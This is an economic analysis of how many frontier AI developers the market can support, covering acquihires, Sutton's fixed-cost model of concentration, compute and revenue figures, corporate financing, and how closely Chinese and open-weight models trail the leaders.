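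The company then fell further behind. In October, its two models scored 25 and 26 on a revised index, while the top five scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service. Harder tests explain part of the drop, but all the models faced the same tests. The company seems good at making small models. In July, its second model, Inkling Small, scored within a point of Inkling with less than a third of the parameters (Artificial Analysis, *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling*, 2026).

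Reflection's Beam made less of an impression than it might have because Meta released a stronger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, the same week. Lambert thinks Beam still matters, because without the two models more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than any Western one. That makes Reflection useful to companies that want an American model they can run themselves, but even the stronger Muse Spark Open was well short of the frontier.

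Safe Superintelligence is harder to assess. Sutskever founded it in June 2024, and FutureSearch found no models, papers or products from it by October 2026. It may have good unpublished results or very little. LeCun's and Silver's labs are betting on methods other than building a better language model, so their absence from the current rankings is expected. They will matter if those methods work. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has also left to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine learning experiments. It could help other developers move faster without ever offering a general model of its own.

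### Pay and the movement of researchers

Researchers are moving both into and out of large technology corporations. Axios described an "exodus of top AI talent" from Google in the summer of 2026, and Meta has hired people from OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. A corporation can weaken a young lab without a formal deal by hiring a few important people one at a time.

High pay should make this worse. SemiAnalysis puts Meta's typical offer at $200 million over four years. Hiring five researchers at that rate would use up nearly all the money AMI Labs has raised and leave almost nothing for chips. A startup therefore has to pay mostly in shares and attract people who believe in its plan, as OpenAI did in 2015. The offers haven't stopped famous researchers from founding labs, but they may make it harder for those labs to keep less famous researchers, who own fewer shares and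 do much of the daily work.

Economists have suggested that companies may also buy teams to gain monopsony power, which lets a dominant employer hold wages down because its staff have few other places to go. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* cites a paper by Bar-Isaac and colleagues called *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*. Top AI researchers have other options today because several rich companies are bidding for them, but low wages could become a problem if fewer companies were developing AI.

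### Competitors gained and lost since 2024

| Company | What happened | Effect on the number of serious competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft hired its team | Doubtful loss: near the frontier, but short of money |
| Character.AI | Google hired its founders | Doubtful loss: exceptional founders, but no general frontier model |
| Adept | Amazon hired its founders | Probably none: already giving up the attempt |
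| Windsurf | Google hired its founders | None |
| Cursor | SpaceX bought it | None yet lost, but it might have become one |
| Thinking Machines, Reflection | Released their own models | None yet gained: both are too far behind |
| Safe Superintelligence | Has released nothing | Unknown |
| AMI Labs, Ineffable, Discovery Loop | Recently founded | None yet gained |

Corporations have removed at most two serious competitors by buying or hiring startup teams, and none of the new labs is a serious competitor yet. If Microsoft reaches the frontier, the Inflection deal may even have helped create a competitor. It moved a team from a startup that could not afford enough chips to a corporation that can, and Suleyman has since led the work that produced MAI-Base-2.

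But this count misses companies that had not had time to succeed. Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023, two years after its founding. If Google or Amazon had hired its founders in 2022, the table would list it as a small lab with no product, and the loss would look negligible. UK merger law partly addresses this problem because the CMA can object to a deal without showing that the startup's next product would probably have succeeded. In Inflection's case, the CMA considered the startup's plans and still found too little competition to protect.

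## Whether rising costs leave room for only a few

Training a frontier model was already expensive when Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. For 2026, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training rather than answering users. If that split holds, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research and training in 2026. That covers a year of experiments as well as the final training runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the GPT-4 figure, but a startup trying to repeat Anthropic's rise would now need far more money.

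### Why a larger seller has lower costs

Research and training cost the same whether a model attracts a thousand users or a billion. OpenAI has around a billion users, so spending $25 billion on research and training comes to about $25 per user, and serving each user costs about another $25. A rival with equally good models and 100 million users would have to spend $250 per user on research and training, or $275 including serving costs, compared with OpenAI's total of $50.

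A market tends towards natural monopoly when the cost per user keeps falling as sales grow. Vipra and Korinek argued in September 2023 that this was true of the market for the most capable models. The same model can plan a holiday or find an error in a program, so a developer can spread the cost of training it over many industries. Vipra and Korinek noted that a single producer would be most efficient, because companies training similar models each pay for the same work, but that this producer would have a great deal of power over prices.

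Vipra and Korinek wrote this early, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. They did not think 2023 costs would keep newcomers out for long, but expected the serious barrier to come with larger models. They predicted intense competition behind the frontier, where chips and engineers are easier to get.

Korinek and Vipra revised the paper fourteen months later. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) reports that 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4 by then. The closeness of the top four labs is better evidence of competition, because GPT-4 was 20 months old and followers can be expected to match a model of that age. When people compared answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred OpenAI's best model to Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, only about 58% of the time. Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after he founded it. Korinek and Vipra now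 described competition as fierce and treated concentration as a future possibility.

The market has become concentrated only in part. In late November 2026, three developers were still close together at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. The leader had also changed, which should be rare if a large early lead in users protects a company. But a natural monopoly means only that one company could supply the market at the lowest total cost. Other companies stay out when they expect to lose money, not because their entry would be wasteful.

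### How many companies can cover the cost

A simple model shows how the number of companies depends on the fixed cost. Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, on AI each year. N identical companies each decide how much to sell, and the price adjusts until customers buy all of it. If one company sells q units out of a total of Q, the price is S/Q and the company's profit before fixed costs is

q × S/Q − c × q,

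where c is the cost of serving one more unit. The company sells more until an extra unit no longer adds to its profit. At that point the derivative with respect to q is zero:

S/Q − q × S/Q² = c.

Since the companies are identical, each sells Q/N, and the equation becomes

price × (1 − 1/N) = c.

Each company therefore keeps 1/N of its revenue after paying its running costs. Its revenue is S/N, so it has S/N² left to pay for research and training, which cost F. New companies enter as long as S/N² is at least F, and entry stops near

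N = √(S/F).

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the same formula and trace it to the economist John Sutton.

Suppose customers spend $400 billion a year and each company's fixed cost is $25 billion. All figures in this calculation are illustrative. The formula gives four companies. Each sells $100 billion and keeps a quarter of that revenue, which just covers its fixed cost. If the fixed cost rises to $100 billion, the formula gives only two companies, each selling $200 billion and keeping half.

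Because of the square root, costs have to quadruple to halve the number of companies, and revenue has to quadruple to double it. The formula also depends on companies limiting their sales enough to keep the price above running costs. If two companies have identical models and each is willing to undercut the other, the price falls until neither has anything left to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to this point in late 2024, because the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

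Prices have evidently held up better since then, at least for Anthropic. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 after paying for both training and serving its models, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127%* (2026). It could hardly have made that profit if competitors had forced its prices down to running costs.

### When developers raise the cost themselves

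The analysis so far has treated F as fixed, like the price of a factory. At an F of $100 billion, a market that grew from $400 billion to $1,600 billion would have room for four companies instead of two. Someone who expects AI revenue to grow enormously might conclude that there will be room for many more developers.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton showed why this may not happen. In some industries, companies attract customers by spending more on research or advertising, so they choose F themselves. In a larger market, a slightly better product brings in more revenue, so a company is willing to spend more to get one. Its rivals must then spend more too or lose customers. If the $1,600 billion market leads developers to raise their fixed costs to $400 billion, there is still room for only two.

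Ford and Stern work through an example in which customers choose the product with the most quality for its price. In a small market, companies offer the minimum quality, and their number rises as the market grows. Once the market passes a certain size, companies begin to compete on quality, and their number slowly falls. With the values Ford and Stern chose, the number peaks at a little over three and then declines towards 2.6, however large the market becomes. Customers still do well, because quality improves faster than prices rise.

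Data from other industries offer some support for Sutton. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, confirmed most of his predictions. Where companies competed through research or advertising, even the least concentrated markets were more concentrated than the least concentrated markets elsewhere, and market growth made room for fewer additional companies.

AI development looks like one of the industries Sutton described, in which companies compete by spending more to improve their products. According to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper, developers' spending on compute for frontier models grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year over 15 years. They kept spending more because more compute made the models predictably better. OpenAI spent three times as much in 2026 as in 2025 to have better models and serve more people, not to meet a technical minimum, and its rivals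 had to respond.

However, Sutton's argument holds only if customers keep rewarding quality. If most of them decide that a cheaper model is good enough, spending more on training wins few new customers, and developers have less reason to do it. A company trying to reach AGI may keep spending anyway, because it hopes to sell something far more valuable than today's models.

### What a corporation gains elsewhere

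A corporation can also earn money from a model without selling it. Meta's models improve its advertising, and Microsoft saves on fees to OpenAI when it uses its own. Call this gain B. A company now stays in the market if S/N² + B is at least F, so the formula becomes

N = √(S/(F − B)).

If S is $400 billion, F is $100 billion and every company gains $60 billion in its other businesses, there is room for three. Each has about $44 billion left from selling AI. With the $60 billion added, that is slightly more than the fixed cost. A fourth company would reduce the $44 billion to $25 billion, and all four would lose money.

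| Customers' spending, S | Fixed cost, F | Gain elsewhere, B | Companies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400bn | $25bn | 0 | 4 |
| $400bn | $100bn | 0 | 2 |
| $1,600bn | $100bn | 0 | 4 |
| $1,600bn | $400bn | 0 | 2 |
| $400bn | $100bn | $60bn | 3 |
| $400bn | $100bn | $20bn | 2 |

This seems to favour the view that large corporations add rivals, but the result changes if only the corporations have the extra gain. Suppose two independent labs share the $400 billion market and each just covers its costs. A corporation with a B of $60 billion can enter at a small profit, which leaves each lab with $44 billion to cover costs of $100 billion. Unless investors cover the loss, the labs leave, and other corporations can take their places. The number of companies would rise from two to three, but all three would be large corporations.

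The leading labs are in a stronger position than this because their models are better than most corporations' and they can charge more for them. Their investors also accept losses now for a chance at very large profits if the lab reaches AGI first. In the formula, that hope has the same effect as a gain in another business, but only as long as investors hold it.

### What developers spend and earn

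Nobody outside the companies knows F exactly. Korinek and Vipra cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million. Late in 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reported that training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could soon cost close to $1 billion. If spending had kept growing by a factor of 3.1 a year after Gemini Ultra, a training run in 2025 would have cost about $1.2 billion, so single runs may have fallen slightly behind the trend.

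But the final training run is only a small part of what a competitor has to pay for. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and other labs follow the same pattern. An entrant that could afford the final run but not the experiments would have to guess at the model's design, which can go badly wrong, as it did with Meta's Behemoth.

Epoch AI has also estimated the total compute five developers were using for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. It measures compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A million H100s would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs of GPT-4's size.

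| Developer | Estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The developer with the most compute had less than three times as much as the fifth, a small gap in a field where OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. Compute alone did not keep Meta or SpaceX out of contention in 2025. It also did not determine the order, since Anthropic was third in this table and had the best model a year later.

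These five developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. The rest serve other companies' models, recommendations, advertising and many smaller uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of AI computing power, and that Google alone has about a quarter. The first four also develop their own models. They could therefore support more frontier developers than they do now if they thought it more profitable than renting out the chips.

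The rental income that large technology corporations would give up by using their own chips may be rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes research suggesting that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. In such a shortage, a corporation with its own chips has assured access to them, but it also gives up more rental income by using them.

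Revenue is also growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as these two labs combined. In total, these eight companies earn roughly $120 billion a year, not counting Google's AI revenue.

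With S at $120 billion and F at OpenAI's $25 billion, the formula gives two companies. That matches SemiAnalysis's description of a two-horse race, but the match deserves little weight, because doubling S to allow for Google and others gives three, and because companies base their spending on the revenue they expect in several years.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, so revenue has grown about 40-fold since then. At its long-run rate, training spending would have grown about 30-fold over the same three years. Both multiples are rough, but they suggest that the ratio of revenue to cost has changed much less than either revenue or cost, so rising costs alone would not have reduced the number of companies the market can support.

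Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. In the third quarter, its spending on compute and infrastructure was almost five times as high as a year earlier, but its revenue was more than twelve times as high, so this spending fell from about one and a half times revenue to 58% of it. As late as December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. Outside investors had to cover losses on that scale for only a short time before the company made an operating profit.

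The improvement may not last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million. This was partly due to a one-off charitable contribution, but Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term compute in those three months. It has promised to buy or lease $895.4 billion of goods and services in the coming years, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A lab that rents its computers can normally spend less when sales disappoint, but long contracts with minimum payments take away much of that freedom.

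The corporations' own spending is larger still. Epoch AI put big technology companies' capital expenditure at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. Epoch AI expected more than $1 trillion in 2027. Most of this money does not go towards developing a frontier model, since the companies also rent data centres to each other's competitors and use them for older products. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build. OpenAI avoided paying that all at once by renting.

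### Whether corporate money is patient

The case for corporate entrants assumes that profits from their other businesses can cover losses on AI for years, which was clearly true until recently. But by June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A corporation in that position has to borrow, sell assets or use up savings to keep spending, so it depends on lenders and investors much as a lab does.

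A large technology company can borrow far more cheaply than a lab. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than two fifths of the capital expenditure Axios reported. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The commitments include leases and guarantees for separate companies that build data centres.

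The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. This circularity matters for the number of competitors because it ties their finances together. Anthropic rents computers from Google and Amazon for much more than the two corporations invest in it, and part of their value now rests on its success. If investors lost confidence in AI revenue, Anthropic might be unable to pay for all the computers it has ordered. Google and Amazon would then lose rental income and the value of their shares in Anthropic just when their own AI products were selling badly.

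In the formula, B would then fall along with S. If the gain from other businesses dropped from $60 billion to $20 billion, the market would have room for two companies instead of three, even if customers spent as much as before. Advertising and online retail would protect Meta and Amazon from part of this drop, because people would go on using social media and buying things. Oracle and the specialist data-centre companies have less protection of this kind.

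AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, the first test of whether the corporations would keep spending. In one week of November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, and prices then partly recovered. Google bought its latest $10 billion of Anthropic shares that month, which suggests patience, though it may have decided on the purchase before prices fell. It is too early to tell whether the corporations will cut back. They order chips and sign leases long in advance, so their spending next spring will depend largely on decisions they have already made.

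Low share prices may also hurt the labs first. A corporation can keep paying researchers and electricity bills from its profits, while a lab that makes little or no profit has to sell new shares, which raises less money when prices are low. Axios reported in late 2025 that some analysts thought OpenAI might face a cash squeeze, and in April that demand for its shares had weakened because it was spending so heavily on compute. This suggests that corporations can wait longer for returns than the labs can, even if they are less patient than they were in 2024. A moderate downturn could therefore force a lab out of the race while the corporations stay in.

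Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute, using Anthropic as his example. He wrote before the fall in share prices, and the Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027. But Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, which suggests he was right at least for the strongest lab.

A company that wants to give up can also recover some of its money, depending on what it has bought. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examines 31 chemical products and reports that they had more producers where sunk costs, which a company cannot recover by leaving, were high relative to running costs. Producers probably stayed because closing a plant would not have brought the money back. A training run is a sunk cost, but a data centre is not while other developers want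 to rent it. If demand for chips collapsed, Meta and SpaceX could no longer earn much by renting theirs out, so they might as well keep using the chips themselves.

### Falling costs behind the frontier

These are the costs of staying at the frontier, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI reduced the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% while improving the model. If customers who are content with last year's ability spend $100 billion a year, and a company can reach that level for $1 billion, the formula gives ten companies. Vipra and Korinek predict a few leaders with many companies behind them, which follows from the same arithmetic.

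Falling costs also help the leaders. Axios notes that chips and software keep getting more efficient, but total spending still rises because people use AI so much more as a result. The leaders can put their savings into larger models and more experiments, so cheaper computing doesn't by itself let other developers catch up. Whether any of those developers are serious competitors for AGI depends on how close they can stay to the leaders.

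## Whether followers can stay close at lower cost

Goldstein and Salib argue that followers will probably always be able to match the leaders' models some months later at lower cost, so the price of a frontier training run does not protect the companies that can afford one from competition. If they are right, the large corporations' budgets buy little more than a lead of about six months.

### Why being slightly behind costs less

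Goldstein and Salib first compare the cost of training with the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. They argue that this upfront cost should not keep out a company that can win a fair share of the revenue. This comparison is the weakest part of their argument, because a developer also has to pay for experiments, and OpenAI's research and training together will cost about $25 billion in 2026.

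Their second premise is that extra compute brings diminishing returns. A model's performance follows a power law in compute, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If a thousand times as much compute halves a model's errors, a model built with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 26% more errors than the leader's, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Many customers would accept that for a much lower price.

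But small differences in error add up over a long task. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one with 26% more errors finishes it 28% of the time. At 300 steps the rates are 4.9% and 2.2%, so the better model succeeds more than twice as often. Similarly, in Amazon's private tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about two thirds as many ordinary coding tasks as Claude Opus 5.5, but only about a fifth as many very long ones.

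The third premise is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better training methods halve this cost every eight months. They compare this to a railway, which would not keep its monopoly for long if rivals could lay the same track for half the price every eight months. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which cost just over $5 million to train in late 2024. It was much better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million.

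Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research again. This is a good reply for a company that wants to match V3, but a follower that wants to stay six months behind a moving frontier needs new methods every year and must develop them or get them from someone else.

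The halving rate also can't explain the whole saving. At that rate, matching a model's ability after six months would still take 59% of the original compute, and it would take more than two years for that to fall to a tenth. Followers have done better than that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. The two models' scores on Epoch AI's index are within the margin of error. The GPT-5 compute figure is speculative, but even if the true figure were half as large, the saving would be more than better methods should produce in that time.

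In the same data, models trained with more compute do not always score higher. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter of the training compute of the original GPT-4 but scores 22 points higher. It scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which used more than 80 times as much training compute, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI.

### What followers get from the leaders

Some of the remaining saving comes from published research. A follower can learn which designs worked and skip the experiments that failed. Even without a paper, it can see from a successful product which abilities are achievable. It can also wait for newer chips that do more work per dollar, if it is allowed to buy them.

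Open-weight models save more money because a developer can start from a trained network. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese labs at first built their models on Meta's Llama and its architecture. American companies now use Chinese models too. Cursor based its coding model on Kimi K2.5, and Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate training data.

Distillation lets a developer copy abilities even from a model whose weights are private, and it is especially useful for hard tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a task it never completes, but a few good worked answers from a stronger model can help it succeed sometimes, and it can then improve by practice. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, which replaces some expensive work by human experts.

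In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models without permission. The agencies call this distillation the core of the companies' strategy and believe that it significantly shortens development and cuts costs. *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle about another outlet's report, says that Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra.

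It is hard to tell how much of a model's ability comes from copying. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot had probably done most or all of its pretraining before Fable 5's release, so copying Fable 5 could have helped mainly in the later stages of training.

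The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek. Its researchers calculated in October that their three-to-six-month lag behind the best American models could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). By that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. Without it, the company would still be a capable developer, but more than six months behind.

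### How far behind Chinese developers are

China has both large corporations and startups that train their own models. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen series. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trains the models behind its Doubao chatbot. Tencent, which owns WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models, and Xiaomi, best known for phones, makes the MiMo models. The main startups are DeepSeek, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

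The corporations' greater wealth has not put them clearly ahead. On 20 April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Max and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI gave them 150.2 and 151.6 points respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. According to FutureSearch, Xiaomi's best model scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, when the top five scored 54 to 58.

The lead among Chinese developers also changes quickly. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 impressed programmers. Investors at times valued the company at more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($128 billion), although its revenue the year before was $106 million. Its shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot released Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026).

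The table shows the estimated lag in months for some of the strongest Chinese models. The method is the same as for Meta's models, but the scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Kimi K3 score is a preliminary calculation from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous newsletter writer.

| Chinese model | Score | American model already at that level | Lag at release |
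|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 142.2 | o1, December 2024 | 5 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7½ months |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5½ months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5 months |

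Each score is uncertain by several points, so the lags could easily be wrong by a few months. The lags also show followers at their closest, because a model is nearest the frontier on the day it comes out. Using an earlier set of scores, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Neither set of figures shows followers clearly catching up or falling behind.

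Kimi K3 looked much closer on other measures. Moonshot reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 calculated from the index that it was about a month and a half behind. A week earlier, Kan and colleagues had written that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier.

The two indexes disagree because they combine tests differently. When scaling01 was writing, the Artificial Analysis index took 58% of its score from tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, which are popular and easy for developers to practise on. The Epoch index first estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected result on a test is

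1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d))),

where a is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and k measures how sharply the test separates models. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results together. A model therefore can't rise far by doing well on easy tests, and Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The longer estimate is more believable for general ability, and results from October support it. 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model. The next day, Artificial Analysis switched to harder and mostly private tests, and the gap grew to 12 points. At the leaders' recent pace of about four points a month, that is a lag of three months, and by late November the lag was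 nearly five months.

Reports that give the gap as a percentage are harder to interpret, because a small percentage can correspond to a lag of several months. Kimi K3 scored about 3% below Fable 5 on the Epoch index and was five months behind. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record.

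### Open-weight models from America and Europe

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their release helps other followers. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI has measured frontier progress at 14 points a year since September 2024, and closing the gap at that rate would take almost seven months, so the four-month figure may slightly understate the lag.

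Until October 2026, Western companies offered little to compete with Chinese open models. Then, within about a week, Meta released Muse Spark Open, Reflection announced Beam, and the French company Mistral announced Large 4. Lambert thinks these models roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He places Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but behind Kimi K3, which was then three months old, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was two months old. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, about 20 points below the leader. Amazon followed in December with its open-weight model Ergo.

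These models trail other followers, but they may still find many users. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. He also thinks Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta gave away a model older than the best one it sold, a move that costs it little and takes business from companies with nothing better.

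Muse Spark Open's licence limits how much the model can help new rivals. A company that earns more than $20 million a month and uses the model in its products needs a separate agreement with Meta. The licence also covers the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether another developer may train on them. Apart from the licence, a company that builds on someone else's weights has not shown that it can pretrain a model itself, which it would need to do if the supplier stopped releasing weights.

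### Chip rules and blocks on distillation

Until recently, Chinese developers could rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when they use large clusters in overseas data centres. The News International reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for large training runs, a cluster that size would need more than seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. A developer could still run many useful experiments on it, but training a much larger model would take too long.

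Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It usually has a major release every six months but expects to need a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources.

A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is no further behind at release. A model that is five months behind at release is 11 months behind when its replacement arrives six months later, and 17 months behind if the replacement takes a year. Going from six months to a year therefore raises the average lag from eight months to 11. Other Chinese developers could release something in between, but their lag also grows if they release less often.

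Z.ai is late with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American labs' better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai has instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times as large.

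Such improvements are one reason not to dismiss the Chinese developers. Earlier chip controls held them back much less than observers expected, and scarcity gave them a strong reason to make training efficient. The new restrictions, however, affect copying as well as chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get through American technology. The benchmarks measure both together. The next few releases from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai will give the first good evidence of how much each contributes.

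### Models that only the leaders can use

Public scores also leave out models that leading labs have not yet released. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April and put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale in June. So for about three and a half months, the company could use a much stronger model in its own research than the public could buy.

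The size of the lag depends heavily on how it is measured. The table of Chinese models shows how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In July, scaling01 used the trend in Moonshot's scores to estimate that the company would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a likely range from early November to late February. That date is more than eight months after Anthropic announced the model and ten months after its employees began using it, about twice the five-month lag in Kimi K3's public score.

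Followers have unreleased models too, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But scaling01 thinks American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add a month to the difference. A follower also has to release its models promptly to win customers while the models are still competitive.

### Close enough for customers

Most customers can tolerate a constant lag of five or six months if the price is low enough. A subscription to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. Chen and Soni reported for Reuters that the model quickly climbed the usage charts on platforms where developers can choose between suppliers. Kimi K3 attracted so much demand that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers (Semafor, *Demand for Chinese AI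 strains compute*, 2026). A shortage of chips therefore limits how many customers a follower can serve, even when its model is good enough to attract them.

China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices explain part of this gap, so it may overstate how strongly customers prefer the newest models. OpenAI and Anthropic still have the customers with the hardest tasks, who will pay a great deal for a model that fails less often.

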